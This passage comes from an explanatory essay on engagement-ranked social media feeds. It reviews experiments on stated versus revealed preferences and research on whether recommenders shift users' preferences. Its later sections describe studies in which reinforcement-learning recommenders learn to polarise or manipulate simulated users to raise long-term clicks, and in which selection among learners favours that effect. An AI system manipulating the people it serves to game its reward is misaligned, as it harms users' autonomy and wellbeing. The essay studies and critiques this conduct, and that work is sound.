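The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. This table shows the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
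|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. But users in this study said they only slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ranking, even though it had led to less time on the site.

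Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility between political sides, but nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and readers' opinions of either side did not differ significantly between them. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people less from those who disagree with them.

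That result depends partly on the small pool of tweets. The engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study measured their reactions at one moment, and those reactions may not last.

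Milli and colleagues studied a ranking that X has since rebuilt, but later research suggests that the mismatch persists. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users and found that X was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' stated values. This supports the earlier finding but is not an exact replication, because Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured broad values, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets.

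### Young adults and the news

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024 for a study of news feeds. All of them said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with lower-quality posts in the study's survey. The researchers judged quality by NewsGuard's ratings of source reliability. When explaining the gap, participants mostly blamed the algorithm, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality.

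Each participant then built a news feed for an invented person. These feeds contained better sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Participants weighed accuracy and diversity against what the invented person would find entertaining and relevant.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. They asked participants to choose for someone else so that participants would worry less about looking good. But people may choose differently for others than for themselves, just as they might pack a healthier lunch for a friend than for themselves.

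### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Surveys about single posts don't show whether people would be better off spending less time on the whole platform. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this by having a randomly chosen group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported higher wellbeing and were less politically polarised, but knew less about the news.

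After a month off Facebook, participants kept using it much less than before. The payment they would require to leave again fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. If they had known exactly what they were getting from Facebook, a month away shouldn't have changed its value to them so much. The value they had placed on it probably came partly from habit, or from a mistaken guess about life without it.

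A larger pair of experiments before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The researchers equate the effect to about 3.8% more people saying they felt happy "often" rather than "sometimes" (Business Today, 2026).

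The Instagram result is the weaker of the two. Reason (2025) points out that it is not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In an exploratory analysis, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, but when researchers look at many subgroups, a few are likely to show large effects by chance. According to Business Today, people also moved much of their time to other apps, so the experiment may have measured the effect of leaving one app more than the effect of spending less time on a phone.

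These experiments are good evidence that more time on a platform doesn't reliably make users happier, though the average harm they found is small. They are weaker evidence about ranking, because someone who deactivates Facebook loses the angry political posts, the birthday reminders and the neighbourhood group all at once, and the result can't show which of them mattered. People also value things other than happiness, and might well accept a slightly worse mood to know what is happening before an election.

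### Letting people set their own limits

An experiment in 2020 came closer to measuring impulsive use. For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Economists who study addiction look for habit formation, where use today increases use later, and self-control problems, where people use something more than they planned.

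To test for habit, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Habit makes a self-control problem worse, because each evening of unwanted scrolling leads to more scrolling later. It isn't harmful in itself, since people who practise the piano also come to play more.

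To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone whose behaviour always matched their wishes would have no reason to pay for limits on their own app use.

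Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. In the two-selves model, this is time beyond what the reflective self wants. The amount varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of people to more than 100 minutes for 13%. A ranking that adds half an hour to everyone's daily use could therefore be welcome to one user and a serious problem for another.

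The remaining 69% matters too, because people can use something too much and still be glad to have it. The researchers estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that users of a single platform get between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. The effects on wellbeing were also modest. The paid group's overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, and the increase from the limits was too small to distinguish from chance.

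There are other reasons to be cautious about the 31% figure. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, and a tool buried in a settings menu would have had a smaller effect. The participants chose to join the study and were not typical of Americans, although adjusting for this made the estimate larger. The data also come from the start of the pandemic and predate much of the growth of short videos, which may have changed how much people use these apps and how hard they find it to stop.

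Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, whereas Daniel, in the two-selves model, forecasts his visits correctly and so quits as soon as a visit would leave him worse off. A person who expects to watch for ten minutes every evening but always watches for an hour may keep coming back to an app that leaves them worse off.

### When leaving alone is worse than staying

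Time spent can overstate value even when people have no trouble with self-control. Suppose all of Ana's friends use the same app. She might demand £40 to give it up for a month while they stay, since she would miss their plans and jokes. She might also pay £10 for everyone, including her, to give it up for that month. An economist who heard only the first answer would record £40 of benefit, although Ana would prefer that nobody used the app.

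In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They had students value the platforms with real money at stake, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms made students better off. When the researchers included the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the total became negative. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

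The two-selves model can represent this as a fall in W, the value of doing something else, because an evening without the app is worth less when everyone else is on it. If W falls from 1 to 0.5 and Daniel still gets 2 per video, the app can become much more moreish before he quits, and his longest average session rises from 20 videos to 40. The videos are no better, but he stays because being off the app has become worse.

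Much of students' social life runs through a few apps, so the result may not hold for older users or for platforms where people mostly watch strangers. But where this kind of trap exists, a screen-time limit won't reveal it, because Ana may have perfect self-control and rationally decide every evening to open an app she wishes nobody had invented.

### The case for engagement

In *Ranking by engagement*, written for the Integrity Institute, Tom Cunningham argues that critics misunderstand platforms' goals. Executives care most about retention, or whether people are still using the platform months later, and would give up a lot of engagement to improve it. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds use the platform on 1% to 9% more days in the long run than people with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10% more time on it. When Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three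 months in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

Retention is better evidence of value than session length. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user's return suggests that they value it on reflection. Optimising for retention also discourages some of the worst content. Cunningham notes that clickbait and copied posts attract clicks but tend to drive people away over time, and that platforms have often increased retention by demoting them. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time reduced clicks in the short term and raised retention later.

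However, coming back shows only that a visit seems better than the alternative. Daniel opens the app whether his utility is 1 or 10. His return is also weak evidence of what he wants if he misjudges how long he will stay, or if all his friends are there. A platform that maximises retention will avoid disappointing people so badly that they leave, but it may have no reason to serve them much better than that.

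Cunningham also observes that content that platforms regard as sensitive, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship, often increases retention, and that users often answer fairly positively when platforms ask about it. Users often rate misinformation as "informative" or "worth my time". In Cunningham's experience, content that gets more engagement tends to get better answers to most such questions. If so, much of what critics dislike about engagement ranking may be what users want, and ranking by their answers instead wouldn't remove it.

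This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues, whose participants preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. "Was this informative?" is about the post, while "do you want to see tweets like this?" is about what the person wants in a future feed. Cunningham also summarizes many companies' unpublished tests only in general terms, so outsiders can't check which questions and content produced the positive answers. Both accounts separate what users prefer from what is good for public debate, and in Milli and colleagues' simulation, people kept the attacks on their opponents.

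### Are stated preferences only aspirations?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. If someone asks for documentaries but chooses a game show every night and enjoys it, the request may describe only the viewer they want to be. People may also answer surveys to please the researcher, and their answers are unstable. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites research in which the same people rated the same item differently on different occasions, and moved their ratings towards a predicted rating the system had shown them.

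The same paper gives some reason to listen to users anyway. It studies MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked people to predict how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. Their predictions were more accurate than the recommender's, which shows that people know something about their own tastes that their viewing history doesn't reveal. This finding doesn't fully answer the economists, because ratings are also self-reports, and a person could overrate documentaries both before and after watching them.

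The screen-time experiment is a better answer because its participants acted on their wishes, blocking their own access to apps and offering money to keep the ability to do so. These choices are also revealed preferences, but participants made them the day before, when the next video wasn't already on the screen. The objection still holds for the roughly 42% of participants who said they didn't want to change how much time they spent on their phones, so a platform would be wrong to assume that all its users were struggling.

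Neither time spent nor survey answers can therefore serve as the true measure of what someone wants. A company has little reason to worry if the two agree, but it needs to find out why if they don't, and it can do so in several practical ways.

### Signs that time and utility have parted

A team can start by asking people at the end of a session how satisfied they are, then comparing their answers with how long they stayed. The cookery and gossip feeds from earlier had identical session lengths, but the model predicts that their users would report very different levels of satisfaction.

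| Videos in the session | Utility on the cookery feed | Utility on the gossip feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

On the gossip feed, satisfaction rises with session length for a while and then falls, because the longest sessions are mostly ones that people failed to end. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform that sees this pattern should consider helping users stop. The survey can be small because the team uses it to judge how far to trust its plentiful data on time, not to score every video. The team can also use the same questions in A/B tests. If changes that lengthen sessions repeatedly lower satisfaction, time spent has become a poor measure of what users want.

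The team can also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. If people want to watch ten videos on average but watch fourteen, the extra four imply a moreishness of 0.8. Eliminating regretted time would be a poor goal, because an app that nobody uses would meet it. When moreish videos are also more enjoyable, as in the example where Daniel's utility peaked at 14.7, users are best served by a feed on which they spend a little time they regret.

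Another sign that time spent doesn't reflect what users want is that fewer people visit but those who do stay longer. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 users open an app each day and watch ten videos each. After a change in the ranking, only 520 open it, but they watch fourteen each. Total viewing rises by 21%, so a company that looked only at the total would count the change as a success. But 80 fewer people find a daily visit worthwhile, and average session length leaves them out because it covers only people who open the app. An A/B test can show whether the new ranking caused the drop.

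Interruptions can also help show whether people want to keep watching. When a feed suggests a break, people who are still interested will carry on. If many leave at once, they were probably continuing on impulse. A rise in the number of users who choose to add breaks or time limits is a similar warning, particularly if it happens as the company gets better at maximising engagement. Autoplay removes a moment when users might have thought about whether to continue. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the team should give less weight to the time people spend on it.

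Some features increase viewing because people enjoy them, so longer use after a launch isn't proof of a problem. Allcott and colleagues propose looking at what users would choose in advance: people who enjoy a feature would want to allow themselves more of it in future, whereas people who struggle to stop using it would want less. A team could ask users each evening whether they want autoplay the next day. If most choose to have it off but leave it running whenever it is on, the extra viewing time is a poor reason to keep it.

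## Finding out whether a recommender changes its users' preferences

In the two-selves model, Daniel's tastes are fixed and the question is how well a feed serves them. A feed may also change his tastes, and if it does, his satisfaction is weaker evidence that it serves him well. Suppose Daniel clicked on 2 of every 100 political posts in January and on 6 of every 100 in June. Three different explanations would produce the same click records.

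In January the system showed Daniel general political news, and by June it was showing him stories about local transport. It may have learned that he would always have read those stories. Or Daniel may have changed for reasons unrelated to the app, because the council announced a bypass behind his house. Or the feed may have changed him, by showing him so many angry posts about drivers that he came to like them. Two comparisons would distinguish between these explanations.

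| Explanation | Daniel's response in January to the posts he saw in June | June response to the same posts by similar people with a different feed |
|---|---|---|
| The system learned his tastes | As high as in June | As high as Daniel's |
| He changed anyway | Lower | As high as Daniel's |
| The system changed him | Lower | Lower than Daniel's |

A company rarely has either comparison available, and click records don't show why anyone clicked. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicks because friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical data on both, although only the first is likely to want an article about national politics next.

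Averages over all users can also mislead because people join and leave a platform. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Suppose 500 moderates click on 2% of political posts and 500 partisans click on 6%, for an average of 4%. If 300 moderates leave, the average rises to about 4.9%, although nobody's interests have changed. A study of preference shift therefore has to follow the same people over time.

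A person's clicks can also change while their preferences stay the same. If Daniel discovers a channel about bicycle repair and watches all of it, he has learned that the channel exists. If a false story convinces him that the council plans to ban bicycles, his beliefs have changed, and he may read more about the council because he still wants to cycle to work. He clicks more in both cases, as he would if his preferences had changed.

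### Why a long-horizon system can gain by changing people

A myopic system maximises only the response to the next item. A long-horizon system maximises responses summed over many future steps, usually through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward. If r₀ is the response to the next item, r₁ the response to the one after it, and so on, the quantity to maximise is

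r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to just under 1 that sets the weight given to later responses. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning that only the next response counts.

Suppose Daniel clicks on 30% of repair guides however many he sees. He clicks on only 20% of posts from a running argument about road tax, but each one he sees raises the chance that he will click on the next by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%. A myopic system always shows the guide, and over 20 posts it gets an average of 6 clicks. A system that always shows the argument has a lower click rate on the first two posts, the same rate on the third and a higher one after that, for an average of 10.2 clicks in all. With an unlimited number of posts, the argument becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.68. Training for long-term clicks therefore rewards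 the system for making Daniel angry about road tax, even though nobody has told it to do so.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences bring in more engagement than others. The platform may have more content that satisfies them, or people who hold them may respond more strongly. Predictability can matter too. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict.

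Kasirzadeh and Evans trace this incentive to a causal path in which a recommendation affects a person's interests, those interests affect later clicks, and later clicks are part of the reward. In their simulation of a political feed, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones succeed more often. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, notes that the simulated users were built to polarise when they saw opposing views. The simulation therefore shows that an algorithm can find and exploit this weakness, but not that real people have it to the same degree.

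### How a myopic system can still cause shifts

A myopic system has no incentive to shape Daniel's future tastes, but it can change them by accident. If he initially clicked on 31% of the road tax posts instead of 20%, the myopic system would show him one because it would rank just above the repair guide. His interest would then rise to 60%, as it would under the long-horizon system. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) mathematically analyses this kind of accidental change for an algorithm that learns from users as if their preferences were fixed, even though its own recommendations are changing them.

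The incentive can also return when engineers choose between systems. Krueger and colleagues trained several learners side by side, each only on its immediate results, and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had made later success easier.

They demonstrated this with a simple task. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training produced learners that predicted zero as intended. When the researchers added the selection process, learners often made worse predictions that made later ones easier. In a simulated news feed, the same process made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility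 of drift into that simulation, so the result shows how selection increases drift but not how easily real readers' interests change.

Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a ranking and keep the best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeatedly retraining and tuning systems built for short-term metrics might push them towards manipulating users over the long term. Suppose a company tests ten rankings built for short-term metrics for three months and keeps the one with the most visits in the final week. If one happens to increase people's appetite for outrage, the company may choose it without knowing why it got more visits. Short tests weaken this pressure because they end before slow changes in taste can affect the result.

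### Russell's claim and the case for doubt

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms that maximise clicks already learn to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. In his view, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithms push users towards extremes. He suggests that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism.

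Sceptics can accept that a sufficiently capable recommender would change its users' preferences and still doubt that present ones do. Changing people is hard, and any gain from making them more predictable may be undetectable amid noise or far smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like.

Noise is a better objection to the idea of finely tailored manipulation than to the idea of a crude push towards a few popular tastes. Suppose one kind of post raises a person's click rate on later posts from 1% to 1.05%. To detect a difference d from a starting rate p, a company needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² later showings in each of two groups, which here comes to about 630,000. A large platform has that much data many times over. But it would need as much again for every other kind of post it wanted to check, and more still to find the sequence of posts that works best on people like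 Daniel.

Whether a recommender gains more clicks by changing a user's preferences or by catering to them depends on how long the change lasts. Replacing a post that Daniel has a 1% chance of clicking with one he has a 2% chance of clicking immediately adds 0.01 expected clicks. Raising his click rate by 0.05 percentage points adds only 0.0005 per post, but if the change lasts for 200 posts, it adds 0.1, ten times as many. If it fades after five posts, the system gets more clicks by showing him what he already likes.

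Russell's wording also conflates two kinds of system. A feed that maximises the chance of a click on the next item is myopic, so it has no incentive to change its users, though it may still change them as a side effect. The incentive he describes arises in long-horizon systems, or in a selection process like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. Long-horizon training is spreading, and Carroll and colleagues cite work on it by YouTube and Meta. But in the same paper, which Russell co-wrote, they also state that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

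### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose a three-step method for a company to estimate, before releasing a new recommender, how the system would change its users.

The company starts with records of which items past users saw and which they chose. It trains a neural network to predict each person's next choice, but makes the network do so indirectly. The network has to produce an estimate of the person's current preferences, and a fixed formula turns that estimate into the chance of choosing each item on offer:

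chance of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β × x·u)

Here u represents the person's preferences, x·u measures how well the item matches them, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best match. Training corrects estimates of u that lead to wrong predictions, so the network gradually learns how preferences change in response to what people see.

The company then simulates the new recommender. The recommender picks a feed for an imaginary user, the network predicts what the user would choose, and the company adds the feed and the choice to that user's history before repeating the process. After many runs, the company has a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

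Finally, the company scores the items that simulated users chose against three sets of preferences: the ones users held at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have formed under a feed of random items. Carroll and colleagues call the last "natural preference shifts". They treat the starting and random-feed preferences as "safe" baselines. If the chosen items still score well against these baselines, the recommender probably hasn't changed users' preferences in an alarming way, but a poor score is a reason to investigate.

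Testing the method required users whose true preferences were known, so the researchers simulated the users too. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them. Users start near 130°. Someone at 130° gets a value of 1 from an item at 130° and −0.77 from an item at 270°. If the feed moves that person to 270°, the item at 270° is worth 1 by their new preferences and still −0.77 by their old ones, but engagement counts only the new value.

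This table shows the total scores when the researchers had full access to the simulated users' preferences. With the penalty, a recommender scores higher when its choices also score well by the two baselines.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
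| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences until the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon system stayed much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

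### What the simulation leaves open

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would be expected to change users' preferences. The simulated users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80° and, above all, near 270°, so a recommender earns more engagement by moving them there. Users also drift towards whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The experiment can't show whether real people's tastes have regions like these.

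The penalised system's good scores are also partly a result of its being trained and judged on the same objective, the equally weighted sum of the three measures in the table. A fairer test would use a measure not used in training, such as whether real users were later glad of what they had seen.

A company couldn't see its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the trained network's estimates. In the simulation, the network's estimated scores for the unpenalised long-horizon system were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by random-feed preferences, while the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. On this evidence, the method could help a company choose the safer of two recommenders but might badly understate the harm done by the worse one.

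Both baselines are also debatable. If Ana takes up Portuguese because of a good lesson in her feed, judging by her initial preferences will undervalue every later lesson. A random feed is also an unrealistic model of life without a recommender, since nobody finds books or friends by drawing them at random from a company's catalogue. If half the catalogue is celebrity gossip, half the random feed will be too, and users may develop a taste for it. In the simulation, the random feed also moved most people towards 80°. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that such baselines ignore whether users welcome the change. Judging whether a change is wrong requires a separate argument, but the baselines are still useful for measurement, because a recommender's effect can only be stated relative to some alternative, and a company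 can report results against several.

The method also forecasts only revealed preferences, because the network's estimate of u is whatever best explains a person's choices. If Daniel starts clicking on more gossip on impulse, the estimate will change even if his reflective preferences stay the same.

### More clicks on less favoured items

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, ask whether recommenders that get more clicks do so by understanding users better. They first show a simulated user each item on its own and record the chance of a click. They treat the items with the highest chances as that user's favourites. They then run a recommender and calculate what share of the user's clicks go to those favourites.

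One of their examples uses travel options that differ in time and price, which can be thought of as a fast, expensive flight, a slow, cheap coach, and a second coach that is slower and more expensive than the first. The flight is the user's favourite. Nobody should want the second coach, but it is what marketers call a decoy, because it makes the first coach look like a bargain. Listing the two coaches at the top cut the flight's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. A company that measured only the click rate would still record a small improvement, because the average chance of a click rose from 25.6% to 26.4%.

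The researchers found the same pattern with simulated users fitted to real records from a search engine. Ranking favourites first produced clicks on 19.6% of results, and 84% of those clicks went to favourites. Choosing whichever order got the most clicks raised the click rate to 23.2% and cut the favourites' share to 55%. Practical ranking algorithms, which had to learn from a mixture of the two, fell in between, with a click rate of about 20% and a favourites' share of 72% to 75%.

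Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but all the users they studied were models, some fitted to real records. The decoy result also concerns a single choice, and someone who books the coach because of a decoy may still prefer flights next week.

A separate test for lasting change used simulated users fitted to records from online games. It measured change on a scale from 0, when a user's ranking of items is the same as at the start, to 1, when it is completely different. A reinforcement learning system trained to maximise clicks scored 0.77. A system that kept recommending by users' initial preferences scored 0.65, so most of the change also occurred under a recommender that wasn't designed to increase clicks.

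### Ratings and reviews by real people

The simplest evidence from real people comes from experiments on anchoring, the tendency to move a judgement towards a number you have just seen, such as a predicted rating. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 anchoring study by Adomavicius and colleagues as evidence that recommenders influence preferences. Because the experimenter controls the predicted rating people see, such a study can show that it changed the ratings they gave. But a higher rating could mean that the person enjoyed the film more, or only that they used the scale differently. To show a change in preference, an experiment would have to find that people later chose different films when no predicted ratings were shown.

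Long-term records of real behaviour have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, studied ratings of Amazon books from 1998 to 2018 to see whether it had become harder for customers to change their tastes. Rystrøm scored each reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, in each period by adding up the reader's ratings, weighted by how well each book fitted the category. A reader counts as having changed when the score goes from well above its usual range to well below it. The "Barrier-to-Exit" is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's scores run 12, 8, 7, 6, 2, and only 12 and 2 fall outside the usual range, the barrier is 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. If they run 12, 8, 2, it is 8.

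After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades. This fits the theory that companies gain from making customers predictable and so make it harder for customers to change. But the rise is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender was responsible, and Rystrøm acknowledges that the study found no "smoking gun". Outsiders can't see the purchases and browsing that Amazon's system relies on, and the study has no comparison group of similar readers without recommendations. The barrier would also rise if reviewers became more generous, because it is a sum of ratings.

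Another problem is that the measure covers only people who rated more than 20 books and whose tastes changed, about 50,000 out of 15 million. It would miss anyone the recommender had kept from ever leaving a category.

A researcher who studies only people who follow recommendations may blame the recommender for a change that also occurs in people who ignore them. Rystrøm describes a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens in which the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the site's recommendations than for those who ignored them. Users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the study can't show that recommendations broadened anyone's taste.

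### Experiments that change people's feeds

Random assignment solves the problem of comparison. Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed their political attitudes. In one experiment, the three-month test of chronological feeds mentioned in the previous section, Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how polarised people were. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two related experiments. One showed people less from politically like-minded sources and the other showed them fewer reshared posts, but neither reduced polarisation.

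These results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes users more extreme and that switching it off would soon reverse this. They are less informative about slower effects, because participants may have used the platforms for years before the experiment began. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may have shaped whom people follow, and that temporarily showing them less from those accounts doesn't undo that influence.

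The same paper adds that these experiments, like A/B tests, can miss effects that spread between people. If Ana's feed becomes calmer but her friends' feeds don't, they will still send her angry posts and argue with her at dinner. As evidence that such interactions matter, *Opinion dynamics* describes a British experiment in which people discussed immigration over Zoom in either like-minded or politically mixed groups. The like-minded groups ended with more extreme opinions and more hostility to the other side, while hostility fell in the mixed groups.

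More recent experiments have found effects on attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* describes one that changed people's feelings towards their political opponents by more than the Meta experiments had, although the researchers had no direct access to the platform's algorithm. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a large field experiment with five alternative rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. One of the five promoted content that challenged political stereotypes. Of ten outcomes the researchers specified in advance, three changed significantly. Polarisation fell, and positive experiences on the platform and active time also changed. Ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce half a false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all three.

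This is better evidence than any simulation that a ranking can change people, because real participants were randomly assigned to feeds. But the researchers designed their rankings to affect attitudes, whereas Russell describes systems that learn to do so while maximizing clicks, so the result doesn't confirm his claim. It is also consistent with the Meta results, since adding a ranking built to reduce hostility could have an effect even if removing an engagement ranking had none.

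None of these experiments directly measured whether people came to want different things from their feeds. Surveys of polarisation usually ask how warmly people feel towards each party, or where they stand on issues, rather than what content they want. Someone could feel warmer towards opponents and still want the same posts as before. Active time measures behaviour, and it can rise because the new feed suits people's existing tastes better.

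### Testing for a shift in what people want

A platform could measure whether its recommender changes users' preferences by adding a step before and after an ordinary A/B test of two rankings. Before the test, it would show everyone the same varied set of posts in random order, record what they click on and ask which kinds they want to see more of. It would then run each ranking on one group for several months and repeat the first step with a new set of posts, again the same for everyone. Because both groups see the same posts in these two steps, a better match between posts and people can't explain a difference between the groups.

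Suppose clicks on angry political posts in the common set rise from 2% to 5% in the group with the new ranking, and from 2% to 4% in the group with the old one. The new ranking caused one percentage point of the rise in its group, and the other two would have happened anyway, perhaps because of an election. If people in the new group also ask for more such posts, their stated preferences have shifted in the same direction as their behaviour. If they click more but ask for fewer, the ranking may have strengthened an impulse they would rather not have.

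The platform should repeat the common set some weeks after returning both groups to the same ranking, because a change that persists is better evidence that preferences have shifted. The screen-time experiment in the previous section included a similar follow-up, which found that people still used their phones less six weeks after the payments had stopped. To catch effects that pass between friends, the platform could assign whole towns or schools, rather than individuals, to each ranking.

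Outsiders can run parts of this test with a browser extension, but only the company can run all of it. The company has little reason to publish a bad result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that the incentives are perverse, since proof that a recommender had manipulated people would count against its owner. A regulator or auditor could ask for the raw results of the common set instead of the company's conclusion about whether anyone's preferences had changed.

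## Deciding which changes of preference are wrong

If a regulator obtains those results and they show that a ranking has changed what people want, the company may still have done nothing wrong. Teachers, newspapers and friends also change what people want, often for the better. No platform can credibly promise to influence nobody, because every ranking has some influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call preventing such influence "an implausible goal" for AI systems and ask which kinds of influence are acceptable.

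Four invented cases show where the main answers disagree.

- Ana's music app ranks songs by expected listening time and keeps slipping jazz between the songs she knows. She skips it at first, but after a year she loves it and goes to concerts.
- Daniel's feed, a long-horizon system, shows him exaggerated posts about bad drivers. In January he said he would hate to become someone who starts the day angry. By June he does start the day angry, and he thinks anyone who doesn't hasn't been paying attention.
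- Ben bets more than he means to and wishes he could stop. His video app ranks by viewing time, and its data show that betting tips hold his attention when his team has lost, so on those evenings he gets more of them.
- Chloe enjoys smoking but wishes she wanted to give it up. Staff at her video app quietly promote films by former smokers to people who seem to smoke, choosing films that explain clearly what stopping involves. By autumn she wants to quit.

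### Hidden influence

A sales manager who wants staff to work late can persuade them by pointing out that summer customers shop in the evening and bring in commission, or coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who leaves at six. Either way, the staff know what the manager is doing and decide how to respond. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation differs from both because it is hidden, and define it as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power".

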